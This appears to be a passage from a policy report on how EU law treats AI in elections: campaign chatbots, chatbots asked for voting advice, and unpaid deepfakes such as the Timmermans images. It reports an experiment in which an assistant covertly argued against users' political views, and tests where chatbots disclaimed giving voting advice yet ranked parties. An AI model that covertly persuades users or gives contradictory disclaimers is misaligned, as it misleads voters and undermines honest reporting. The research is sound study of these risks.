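All these people knew they were talking to AI or could easily have guessed, and this did little to protect them. According to Waldron, the researchers in both December 2025 studies told every participant that they were talking to a machine. The disclosure that Article 50(1) requires lets voters know they are talking to AI, but there is little reason to expect it to make the arguments less persuasive.

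### Whether the effects carry over to campaigns

Participants in these experiments agreed to talk about politics, and researchers usually paid them. Real voters can ignore a text or close a chat window. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the *Nature* study, notes that the effects may not carry over to real politics because participants knew the bot would try to persuade them. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Waldron that it is hard to get people to engage with a bot at all.

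Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this outside a one-off survey. They built an AI assistant that 3,160 registered voters in three US states used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an unmodified assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

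Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a hypothetical ballot question, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Four in ten users in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the argument, although the researchers had picked a subject that comes up easily and added features to encourage economic discussions. When the argument did appear, its median length was 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users who were likely to encounter it more often were no more persuaded. The hidden-persuasion group also rated the assistant as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

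Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. The evidence supports this conclusion for companies' everyday assistants. It is less conclusive for campaign bots, because they argue openly, as the chatbot did in the single conversation that had a large effect. But a campaign bot doesn't have a paid participant who has agreed to stay. None of these experiments measured the effect of a bot that a real campaign had sent to its own voters.

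A hypothetical example shows how much that matters. Suppose a party texts 100,000 opposition voters and 2% of them hold a real conversation with its bot. If the bot changes the vote of one in ten, the party gains 200 votes, or about 67 if only a third of the effect lasts until polling day. That would decide very few elections, but the conversations cost almost nothing, and a village council seat can be decided by fewer votes.

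The people who reply may also be those who already like the party. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions, which raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models changed opinions mostly among people who did not support the cause, but prompted action mostly among people who already did. Signing a petition takes less effort than voting, and the participants were again paid, but a campaign bot may still be better at getting supporters to vote than at winning over opponents.

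## General-purpose chatbots asked for voting advice

Unlike the campaign bots in the last section, ChatGPT doesn't belong to a party, but a Riverland voter can still type in views on housing and farm subsidies, ask it which party to vote for, and may well get an answer. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and about 42% of those users look up information with them, according to a 2026 Pew survey reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). McQue also found that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates before the November midterms.

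Two of the four EU laws do little to protect voters who ask a general-purpose chatbot for advice. The Political Advertising Regulation almost certainly doesn't apply to ChatGPT's answers, because no party pays OpenAI for them, OpenAI is not a political actor, and it did not design them to sway a vote. The GDPR protects the political opinions a voter types in, but it doesn't regulate the quality of the advice. The AI Act's duty to disclose that a machine is answering adds nothing, because people who open ChatGPT already know that. Any real protection has to come from the AI Act's high-risk category or the Digital Services Act.

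### When a general chatbot counts as high-risk

Under paragraph 437 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, general-purpose AI systems stay outside point 8(b) if they offer "sufficient safeguards against a use influencing electoral processes". One example is a chatbot that clearly replies that it cannot give voting advice. Another is a chatbot that provides only neutral facts, such as how, when and where to vote, how to register, how the institutions work, and objective information about parties and candidates, for instance links to their official websites.

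The paragraph does not state what happens to a chatbot without such safeguards. EPD concludes that the law can then treat it as high-risk, like a dedicated voting aid. EPD welcomes this but calls the rule "somewhat buried". EPD's conclusion needs another step, because a chatbot without safeguards might not be intended to influence an election.

The rule that already puts vendors of all-purpose text generators at risk also applies to chatbots asked for voting advice. If a provider does not consistently exclude a foreseeable high-risk use, that use counts as intended. People foreseeably ask ChatGPT whom to vote for, so giving voting advice counts as an intended use unless OpenAI consistently rules it out.

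This is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which leaves it to the provider to state the intended purpose and has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside it. The European Commission's draft repeats this distinction, but two paragraphs later it uses foreseeability as a sign of what the provider intended. A company could argue in court that staying silent about a use does not amount to specifying it. It could also point to the recommender systems in paragraph 437, which stay outside the category without any safeguards.

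The Commission has a reasonable answer to both points. If only explicit statements counted, a provider could avoid the rules by saying as little as possible, and a company that advertises an assistant for every kind of question has specified a purpose, though a very broad one. A chatbot also differs from a recommender system, which mixes political posts with everything else. A chatbot that names a party in reply to "Who should I vote for?" has recommended a vote. The Commission's answer is weaker when a chatbot names no party but describes one side's farm policy more warmly than the other's. A court that read the Act's definition strictly would probably side with the companies in that case, and perhaps in the first case too.

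If the Commission's reading holds, providers would have to apply risk management, documentation and human oversight to the whole assistant, including functions unrelated to elections, because the classification attaches to the system. The exemption for minor tasks would probably not help, because it excludes systems that profile people, and matching someone's opinions to a party closely resembles profiling. Providers would therefore have a strong incentive to make their chatbots refuse to give voting advice. According to the draft, the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only once their design changes significantly. Assistants get new models so often that this should not exempt them for long, though the draft leaves open whether a new model is a significant change.

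A ban in the terms of service would not be enough by itself. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* already forbids public-facing campaign chatbots, automated outreach and the use of its tools to decide which voter should get which message. It allows a campaign to draft a speech or brainstorm slogans that a person will deliver. These rules address people who campaign and don't cover a voter who asks ChatGPT for advice, so the safeguard for that case has to be in how the model answers.

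### Dedicated voting aids

Voter advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer and Kieskompas, ask people about political issues and show which parties agree with them most. The European Commission lists AI systems that do this as high-risk because it says their personalised recommendations "can steer preferences" towards particular parties.

That reasoning is odd because it rests on what the tool can do, while the rest of the draft stresses what it is meant to do. Most makers of voting aids want to inform people and do not care which party comes first. The Commission seems to assume that anyone who recommends a party to an individual intends to influence that person's vote. If so, the assumption also covers a chatbot that makes such a recommendation, and the Commission's treatment of general chatbots is more consistent than it first looks.

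A footnote excludes most of the established tools, because a questionnaire with fixed scoring is not an AI system under the Act and the high-risk rules therefore don't apply to it. Media companies usually fall outside point 8(b), but the draft mentions voting aids as a possible exception. A regional newspaper could therefore run an ordinary quiz without these obligations, but become a provider of a high-risk system if it replaced the scoring with a language model.

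Some evidence suggests that AI voting aids report party positions less reliably than fixed quizzes do. Before Germany's 2025 federal election, a team at TU Dortmund University compared the answers of two AI tools, wahl.chat and wahlweise.info, with the parties' own responses to 38 statements in the Wahl-O-Mat quiz (*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, 2025). Wahl.chat departed from the party's position in about one case in four and wahlweise.info in about one in two, and the answers depended heavily on how the user phrased the question. A fixed quiz has faults too, since somebody has to choose the statements, but it cannot misreport what a party answered.

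### What the tests found

Shortly before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four general-purpose chatbots with the voting advice tools Kieskompas and StemWijzer. *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user had asked. For one chatbot the share was over 80%.

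Chatbots asked for voting advice put the PVV first in about 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA first in about 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), which names ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok among the chatbots. The research programme AlgoSoc notes that several parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, were almost never suggested, even when the voter's views matched theirs perfectly. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA had been the two largest parties at the previous election, so the models may have repeated the names that appeared most often in their training data.

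In a Danish study that found a different kind of bias, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues put several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, through a candidate test that the news site Altinget had made for the 2022 general election. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that all the most popular chatbots favoured certain parties, mostly in the centre or to the left of it. The test was four years old by then, and its questions may have been in the models' training data, so the result is better evidence of a general bias than of the answers a Danish voter would have received in 2026.

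The most useful test for paragraph 437 comes from Hungary, where Liberties published *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) five days before the April election. According to Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, the researchers took questions from the voting aid Voksmonitor and wrote five sets of beliefs, each an exact match for one of the five parties standing. They gave each set 20 times to both ChatGPT and Gemini, ten times with a direct question about whom to vote for and ten times with a request for percentage matches, for a total of 200 runs.

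Every profile had a correct answer, so the researchers could count a wrong one as an error rather than a difference of opinion. Both systems often failed to name the right party. They usually recognised voters who agreed with Fidesz, but often matched supporters of Tisza, which went on to win a two-thirds majority, with other parties. The same prompt could also produce quite different percentages between runs, and even a different list of parties. Liberties does not argue that any of this affected the election result.

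Both chatbots often said they could not tell users how to vote, then ranked the parties or suggested which fitted best. Read literally, the Commission's first example treats a chatbot as having a safeguard if it "clearly" replies that it cannot give voting advice, so these two would have passed. Simon thinks the careful opening may even have made the advice more believable. If the final guidelines keep the example, they should make clear that the reply has to end with the refusal. The simplest check would be to repeat the Hungarian test and count how many answers still name a party after refusing.

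A chatbot that gives only neutral facts, as in the second example, can still get the polling date wrong. Summer's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* reports that BBC Wales sent questions from "undercover voters" to several popular chatbots before the 2026 Welsh parliament election and got inaccurate and confusing details back. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI before the American midterms and found incomplete and inconsistent answers, though accuracy was improving. Under paragraph 437, a chatbot that gives only official information is not high-risk even if some of that information is wrong, so the Act's accuracy requirement for high-risk systems does not apply to it.

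Bias can also be deliberate. *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen* (Fratzscher 2026), a study for the German economic institute DIW, asked five chatbots to act as economists and predict how four possible governments would do, nationally and in Saxony-Anhalt, if each carried out its whole programme. According to Fratzscher's summary, SuperGrok, from Elon Musk's xAI, rated an AfD government the most effective on just under half of the indicators, but the study's table shows that it did so on at least 21 of the 37 national ones. ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot never put the AfD first, and DeepSeek did so only once, on reducing immigration.

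Fratzscher did not ask for voting advice, but a voter could easily read the answers that way. SuperGrok relied mostly on the AfD's own documents, and Fratzscher infers that its makers bias it on purpose, noting that Musk has repeatedly endorsed the party. The lopsided sourcing is well documented, but the motive is a guess, since a model that searches the web differently could produce the same pattern by accident. A guess would not be enough under the AI Act. Regulators determine a chatbot's intended purpose from sales material, and a company that secretly tuned its chatbot for one party would be unlikely to say so there.

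### ChatGPT's status as a search engine

The Digital Services Act may be the better instrument here because its application depends on what kind of service a chatbot is, not on intention. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and lawyers disagreed for some time about whether a service that writes its own answers fits. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that it does, because classification should depend on the function the service performs for its users. A Commission source made a similar argument in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, reasoning that ChatGPT can send a user to a website on request. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

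The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web", and therefore as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The designation settles who supervises OpenAI's handling of risks, but not who is liable for ChatGPT's answers. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) points out that the Digital Services Act does not place search engines in any of its three categories of intermediary, which determine when a company escapes liability for other people's content. It is hard to see how those categories would fit text that ChatGPT composed itself.

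It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the monthly users that OpenAI declared are users of the search function. Much ordinary chat involves no search. A Riverland voter who asks about farm subsidies might get an answer based on this week's news pages or only on the model's training, and would probably not notice the difference.

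Vermeulen and Lemoine think the decision does not distinguish between the search and chat functions. They add that even if it did, OpenAI must assess the risks of "related systems", which could include the chat function. The Commission's new investigative powers also cover related systems. Including the chat function seems the more sensible reading, since a rule that covered voting advice only when the model looked something up would be easy to avoid.

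When the extra duties begin, four months before Riverland's election, OpenAI will also have to pay for independent audits, and vetted researchers will be able to request data for studying systemic risks. Researchers had to run every test described above without OpenAI's records, using questions they made up. Those records could show how often real voters ask for advice and what answers they get, though the privacy of those conversations will limit what OpenAI can hand over.

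ChatGPT is the only stand-alone assistant among the 28 services that the European Commission had designated by the end of August. Before that month, the only very large search engines on its list were Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. The designation of Google Search also covers the AI answers inside it, and that of X covers Grok, which the Commission began investigating in January 2026. The separate Gemini app, which did as badly as ChatGPT in the Hungarian test, was not on the list, and neither were Claude or Copilot. Simon sees a governance gap here between the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, and wants regulators to treat any system that can influence voting behaviour as a "democratic-impact" system, whatever its product category.

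### The code for the largest models

The AI Act also places duties on companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever products use them. These companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Act defines to include serious harm to democratic processes. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. Signatories must always examine the risk of harmful manipulation, along with three others: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, and cyberattacks. They have to test the model, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and report to the Commission's AI Office.

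The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The trained persuaders in the campaign bot experiments fit this definition, but the Dutch result fits it poorly, because a chatbot that keeps recommending the same two parties misleads many people without any strategy. A model that its developer had secretly tuned to favour one party would fit much better.

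OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers manipulation. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements. Unlike the high-risk rules, these duties will already be in force when Riverland votes, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. But they concern the model as a whole, and a developer could fulfil them fully without checking what its chatbot tells voters in a regional election.

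### Paid political content

In late August 2026, OpenAI brought advertising in ChatGPT to Europe, extending it to 31 countries for people on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). The advertisements appear below the answers. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they are labelled and do not affect what the chatbot writes.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, prohibits advertisements for or against political actors, elections, public policy or contested social issues. It also bars all advertising from conversations that involve political persuasion or campaigning. The ban covers encouragement to vote and any advertisement from a government body, so an election authority couldn't pay to remind ChatGPT users of polling day. Google and Meta no longer sell political advertising in the EU, presumably including any space in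 their assistants.

If OpenAI sold political advertisements in the EU, it would be a publisher under the Political Advertising Regulation and would have to attach labels and notices. Its policy avoids this, but political advertisements can get past a ban, as the monitors in Hungary found with Meta's. From January, OpenAI must keep a public archive of its advertisements, including the advertiser, dates, targeting criteria and reach, for a year after each last appears, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The archive should let researchers find political advertisements that got through, which they can no longer do with Google's deleted archive.

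OpenAI does not yet personalise advertisements in the European Economic Area, but it does match them to the subject of the current chat. This raises a further problem, because a chat about politics can reveal the user's opinions, and the Digital Services Act forbids platforms from targeting advertising by profiling people on sensitive data. Keeping advertisements out of political chats avoids most of this risk, provided the software recognises those chats. People have already raised questions with the Commission about the advertisements' transparency and targeting, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

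A party can also pay to influence a chatbot's answers without buying an advertisement. Suppose the Riverland Party pays an agency to write web pages on farm subsidies in a style that chatbots tend to quote, as some American candidates already do with their own material. The agency would probably be providing a political advertising service and would have to keep records of the work. But the pages are on the party's own website, which has no publisher in the regulation's sense, and OpenAI is not paid to repeat them. A voter who asks ChatGPT about subsidies could read the party's paid text as the chatbot's own summary, with no label showing who paid for it. The most promising check is OpenAI's risk assessment, which Vermeulen and Lemoine think should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources.

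## AI images and videos posted without payment

The videos that Riverland's supporters make at home produce no invoice, unlike the web pages that a party pays an agency to write for chatbots. In one video, a rival leader promises to close the regional hospital. Nobody commissioned it or paid a platform to show it. Unpaid posts have mattered more to European campaigns since Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising, and the Political Advertising Regulation deliberately does not require labels on them. The AI Act's rules on marking and labelling AI content might still help a voter who sees the hospital video, as might the Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections.

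### Why an unpaid post needs no political label

Two separate exemptions cover the hospital video, one of which depends on payment. The definition of a political advertising service in Article 3(5) of the regulation excludes online intermediaries that take no payment for spreading "the specific message". The platform hosting the video is therefore not a publisher, and there is no one else to attach a label. Recital 47 applies the same reasoning to content that users upload. Because this exemption depends only on payment, it applies whoever posts the content, even a prime minister.

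The other exemption, in recital 30, covers opinions that people express in a personal capacity. These fall outside the regulation altogether, so even its targeting rules do not apply to them. A party cannot claim this exemption, and a candidate promoting their own candidacy probably can't either. A private supporter usually can, though it is doubtful whether a forged promise in somebody else's voice counts as an "opinion". Either way, the supporter's post does not need the label, because it is unpaid.

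The legislators had a good reason not to require labels on every unpaid political post. Platforms would have to decide which posts are political, and recital 54 rules out any general duty to monitor political content. Even in Hungary, where Meta had only paid advertisements to check, it could not reliably tell which were political. But without such a requirement, a home-made video can reach more people than any advertisement the Riverland Party could afford, with less information attached.

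The words "the specific message" also leave some room for a party to buy reach without buying an advertisement. Some platforms sell subscriptions that make everything a subscriber posts more visible. The subscriber is not paying for any particular post, so on a plain reading the exemption still applies.

The regulation covers paid influencers because recital 47 withdraws the exemption when a third party has paid the user. If the Riverland Party gives a local comedian €300, or a weekend in a hotel, to post the hospital video, the comedian is selling a political advertising service. As the publisher, the comedian must label the video with the party's name and link to a notice of the payment. The platform has no duties under the regulation's transparency rules because nobody paid it. The comedian has probably never heard of these duties, and only the comedian and the party know about the payment.

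Payments are harder to classify when they are only loosely tied to a post. Under recital 30, an opinion stops being personal when somebody pays "for, or in connection with" it. Suppose the party hires the comedian to host its summer fair, and a week later the comedian praises the party online without being asked. One such post is weak evidence of a connection, but if the comedian keeps praising the party around the time of paid work, an authority could reasonably treat the fees and the praise as connected. Advertising income that the platform shares with the comedian is different, because the platform is paying for attention in general and not for the political message.

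### The hidden mark

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the provider of a system that generates or manipulates images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read. The duty applies whoever uses the system and whether or not anyone pays to post the output. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a family that puts deepfakes on its Christmas card. The family need not label the card, but the provider must still mark the pictures. The hospital video should therefore carry a mark if the supporter made it with an ordinary commercial tool.

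Providers must also offer a way to detect the mark. As far as technically feasible, marking and detection must work reliably, survive common alterations and deliberate attacks, and be compatible with other companies' systems. Standard editing is exempt, so a program that crops a photograph or corrects grammar need not mark the result. The exemption does not cover cloning a real person's voice or generating a realistic video of an event that never happened.

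The grace period for older generators ended on 2 December. But files generated before 2 August 2026 need no mark, and some will still be circulating when Riverland votes.

The mark does little for people who just watch a video. The Act requires the information to be available at the time of "first exposure", which the Commission takes to mean the moment when somebody opens the detection tool to check a file's origin. A voter who suspects nothing won't open it. A platform could read the mark and display a notice, but the guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve marks and make them identifiable. This is how the posts that AI Forensics found in France could carry a hidden watermark but no label.

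People who want to avoid the mark can probably do so. The duty covers complete AI systems released under open-source licences, but not models or components on their own. If somebody downloads such a model and uses it on a home computer to make an unmarked video, it is unclear whom an authority would hold responsible.

The European Commission published the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote the code, which is voluntary and adds no new duties. One section covers marking and detection by providers, and the other covers labelling by deployers, with an optional EU icon in three variants. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can show compliance by following it. Companies that do not sign have to prove compliance in some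 other way and can expect more requests for information.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). The 103 signatories of the section on marking include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and the image company Black Forest Labs. The list does not appear to include TikTok or xAI, the maker of Grok. The 219 signatories of the section on labelling are mostly companies such as publishers and advertising agencies, with a few public bodies, including the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. No political party seems to be among them, although parties have been posting deepfakes.

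### The visible label

Article 50(4) is the rule that could let a viewer know the hospital video is fake. It requires deployers who make a deepfake to disclose this in a way people can see or hear without special tools, so the hidden mark does not count. The notice must be there when someone first comes across the video, including while scrolling through a feed.

The Commission reads "deep fake" broadly. The content must resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful, but the subject need only be something that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented farmer weeping over a lost subsidy therefore counts, as does one of a cloned politician. The maker need not intend to deceive anyone. It may be enough that the likely audience includes children or elderly people who would take the video for real. A sphinx flying over the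 Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, and neither is a cartoon of a historical event, so most of the Riverland supporters' cartoons need no label, regardless of who makes them.

The maker of a satirical deepfake must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the joke. This lighter rule applies only if the satire is evident to the audience, and a video that is both informative and creative falls under the ordinary rule. The American clip in which John Cornyn dances with Jasmine Crockett would probably qualify for the lighter rule. The clip in which Jon Ossoff appears to say that he has only seen a farm on Instagram probably would not, because a viewer could easily take it for a real remark.

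The exception for AI text on matters of public interest that a person has reviewed is narrower than campaigns may expect. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts, and "cursory editorial approval" is not enough. The exception no longer applies if AI software changes the substance of the text after the review. Riverland's press officer, who changed one word of the farm subsidy leaflet in ten seconds, has not met this standard. The leaflet therefore probably needs a label under the AI Act, even though it needed none under the advertising regulation.

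None of this applies to the supporter who made the hospital video, because Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity from the Act's duties for deployers. The Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The exemption does not cover anyone who regularly earns money from the activity or acts on behalf of an organisation that is itself a deployer. A volunteer who makes videos under the direction of the party's media team is therefore acting on the party's behalf, and the party must label the videos.

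The table applies both labelling rules to the hospital video.

| Who makes and posts it | Political advertising label | Visible AI label |
|---|---|---|
| A supporter at home, unasked | No | No |
| A creator who regularly earns a share of the platform's advertising income | Probably not, because nobody paid for this message | Yes |
| An influencer whom the party pays | Yes, from the influencer | Yes |
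| Party staff, on the party's own account | No | Yes, from the party |
| The party, sharing a video that a supporter made unasked | No | No |
| Party staff, with payment to the platform for reach | Yes, from the platform | Yes, from the party |

The fifth row is the most awkward because, according to the Commission, somebody who only passes on AI content, without having had any say in how the AI was used, is not a deployer. The Riverland Party could therefore pick the most damaging deepfake from its supporters' accounts and share it with all its followers without a label. The Commission encourages organisations in that position to inform viewers but does not require it. Even asking for the video would not necessarily make the party a deployer, because the Commission does not count a company as one if it commissions an advertisement without controlling whether and how the agency uses AI. The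 party would probably have to label the video if it had directed how the supporter used the AI tool.

The personal exclusion is open to challenge. The Act excludes "purely personal" activity, and a fake speech posted to the whole world a week before an election does not obviously fit those words. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice refused to treat publication on the open internet as a purely personal or household activity under data protection law. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the Court, and if it read the AI Act in the same way, the supporter would have to label the video. However, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million, and few legislators would want a teenager with a video app to risk a fine that large.

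*Lindqvist* also means that the GDPR probably covers the supporter even if the AI Act does not. A fake video of an identifiable living person uses that person's data, so its maker needs a legal basis for using it. National laws on defamation and on the use of a person's image or voice also apply. These rules give the rival leader grounds to complain, but they don't require anyone to tell voters that the video is fake.

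### The Timmermans images

The clearest European case of unpaid AI content by politicians comes from the Netherlands, and it centred on a label that no law required. In October 2025, the newspaper de Volkskrant revealed that two sitting MPs for the far-right PVV, Maikel Boon and Patrick Crijns, were secretly running a Facebook page full of AI-generated anti-immigrant material. According to DutchNews' *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats* (2025), they had managed the page since 2014, and it drew 500,000 unique visitors a day and over a million at its peaks.

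The posts often showed Frans Timmermans, who led the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. An image from 24 July showed two police officers leading him away in handcuffs. More than 800 people liked it, and the comments included at least ten death threats. Leiden University's *Spreading fake AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans is slander* (2025) describes another image, in which he steals money from white people's bags to give to refugees.

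GroenLinks-PvdA reported both MPs to the police two days before the general election. Bart Schermer, a privacy expert at Leiden, considered the images slander, which can carry a two-year prison sentence. The page disappeared shortly after de Volkskrant approached the two men. The PVV's leader, Geert Wilders, who had used material from the page on X, apologised to Timmermans and called the actions "inappropriate and scandalous", but announced no measures against the MPs. DutchReview's *Two right-wing PVV MPs caught creating fake AI images of opposition leader* reports that Wilders's rivals did not consider this enough.

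GroenLinks-PvdA therefore turned to criminal law. When the story broke, the AI Act's labelling duty would not apply for another nine months. The advertising regulation had applied in full for about two weeks, but as far as is known nobody had paid to promote the images. Members of parliament are political actors, so their posts count as political advertising because of who is behind them, but without a payment there was no publisher to name them. Above all, visitors to the page did not know that two politicians from a rival party ran it, which is the kind of information the regulation is meant to provide.

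The same images would probably need an AI label today. Boon and Crijns could argue that the page was a private hobby, but that would be hard to defend because they were 23rd and 24th on their party's list and posted material that helped it. They might also plead satire. The Commission's examples of satire include a humorous image of a politician made to criticise that politician's policies. The picture with the refugees comes closer to this than the one with the handcuffs, which looks like news. Wilders would not have had to label anything, because he only passed images on.

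The label may not have helped much. People who write "Hang him" under a picture may not care whether it is real. To enforce the duty, an authority would also first have had to find out who ran an anonymous page, which took a newspaper investigation.

### What very large platforms must do

Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must reduce systemic risks regardless of who made the hospital video or whether anyone paid. Article 35(1)(k) lists one possible measure that fits the video closely, marking deepfakes prominently when the platform displays them. The Commission points out that this is broader than the AI Act's label because it covers fakes that people make with any tool.

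But platforms may choose measures other than those listed in Article 35, and their duty concerns the service as a whole, not any single video. The rival leader therefore can't use this article to demand a label on the hospital video. The leader can instead report the video as illegal content, for instance as defamation, because a deepfake can be illegal even if it is correctly labelled. The platform then has to decide on the report.

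The Commission published election guidelines for platforms in March 2024, ahead of that June's European elections, as EUbusiness' *EU guidelines to guard against 'systemic risks' online for Euro-elections* (2024) reported. The guidelines recommend that platforms where people can create or spread AI-generated content assess its particular risks, clearly label deepfakes and other AI content, and adapt and enforce their terms of service accordingly. They aren't binding, but a platform that doesn't follow them has to show that its own measures work equally well.

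Most of what the EU has added since then concerns cooperation. The European Commission and the national regulators compiled a toolkit of methods the regulators have tried in their own elections, and the Commission plans to update it. The Commission also relies on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, whose Rapid Response System lets fact-checkers and other participants alert platforms to urgent cases during a campaign. The European Democracy Shield adds a plan for an incident and crisis protocol under the Digital Services Act, so that EU and national authorities can coordinate faster when somebody interferes in an election.

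Critics wanted firmer steps. Tech Policy Press criticized the Democracy Shield in *EU's Democracy Shield prioritizes coordination with tech firms over enforcement*. In *The shield for democracy is here*, Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, points out that Article 35 names changes to algorithms as a way to reduce systemic risk, and she wants the Commission to order them. In March 2026, the month of France's municipal elections, President Emmanuel Macron asked the Commission to update the 2024 guidelines urgently. He wanted stricter controls on platforms' algorithms and a stronger role for member states, according to Tar and Bertuzzi (2026) in *Macron calls for urgent update of EU digital rules guidance*.

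Geese and Macron have a point about algorithms. The recommender system largely determines how many people see an unpaid video, as a media budget does for an advertisement, and labels don't change that system. But demanding changes to it is riskier than demanding labels, because a government could misuse the power to tell a platform which political videos to show less often. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier seemed to have this worry in mind in October 2026, when he stressed that the Commission does not want to influence results or favour any candidate.

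The Dutch election of 29 October 2025 shows that official reporting of misleading posts is a poor tool against large networks of accounts. The interior ministry had the status of an election flagger, which lets it report posts to platforms through a special channel. The ministry says it used this status twice around the vote, once with X and once with Meta. The HEIO consortium, a group of researchers who monitored the campaign, found a surge of AI-generated content and failures of moderation. It also traced about 23,000 accounts in Vietnam that had spent a month liking posts on Timmermans's own Facebook page, and thousands of accounts in Nigeria, Ghana and Ivory Coast that spread polarising and far-right posts on X.

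### AI videos in Hungary's 2026 campaign

Besides Fidesz's own deepfakes, the best-documented AI videos of Hungary's campaign are the war videos of the page "Not Our War". Its operators paid to promote them, so the advertising regulation should have applied. If the operators had posted them without paying for promotion, the videos would have reached the page's few followers first and would not have needed a label on funding.

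The videos also carried no AI notice, but this broke no EU rule because Hungary voted in April 2026 and Article 50 began to apply in August. A similar timing gap arose in France a month earlier. A party that published such videos now would have to label them, because the Commission counts depictions of soldiers and battles that could plausibly exist as deepfakes, even if they are invented. It is less certain that anyone could enforce this against "Not Our War", since an authority would need to know who ran it.

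That left the Digital Services Act to cover AI videos posted without payment, and it bound the platforms but not the people who made the videos. Meta removed few of even the paid videos by "Not Our War", so it may not have been strict with unpaid ones either. Fidesz lost the election heavily, which suggests that unlabelled AI videos are not always effective.

### The cases against TikTok and X

The most important test of the systemic risk duties concerns Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, won the first round on 24 November. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election, partly because of intelligence findings about Russian influence operations. On 17 December the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok, which it suspected of not properly assessing and reducing risks to the election. The Commission focused on TikTok's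 recommender system and policies for political advertising and paid political content, according to the announcement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*.

The case therefore concerns how content gains reach, not whether it is synthetic. It is still the closest precedent for unpaid AI videos, because a finding against TikTok would show how much a platform must do when someone fakes the popularity of posts that no law requires anyone to label.

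TikTok's own disclosures contain evidence for both sides. *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (Hodea, 2026) summarises a report in which the company listed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians that it removed in 2024, and more than 5,500 election-related items that it took down for breaking its misinformation rules. A later disclosure describes a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that tried to promote Georgescu and the AUR party with mass comments, according to *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (Romania Insider, 2026). The figures show that TikTok was looking for manipulation and that there was a lot of it to find, and the largest network dates from December, after the first round.

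The proceedings have been slow. Romania elected a president in a new vote in May 2025, but the Commission was still collecting facts in January 2026. On 8 October 2026, Regnier confirmed that the investigation was under way, that TikTok risked a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and that the Commission was also using evidence from other countries' elections. The Commission had not found TikTok in breach at that point.

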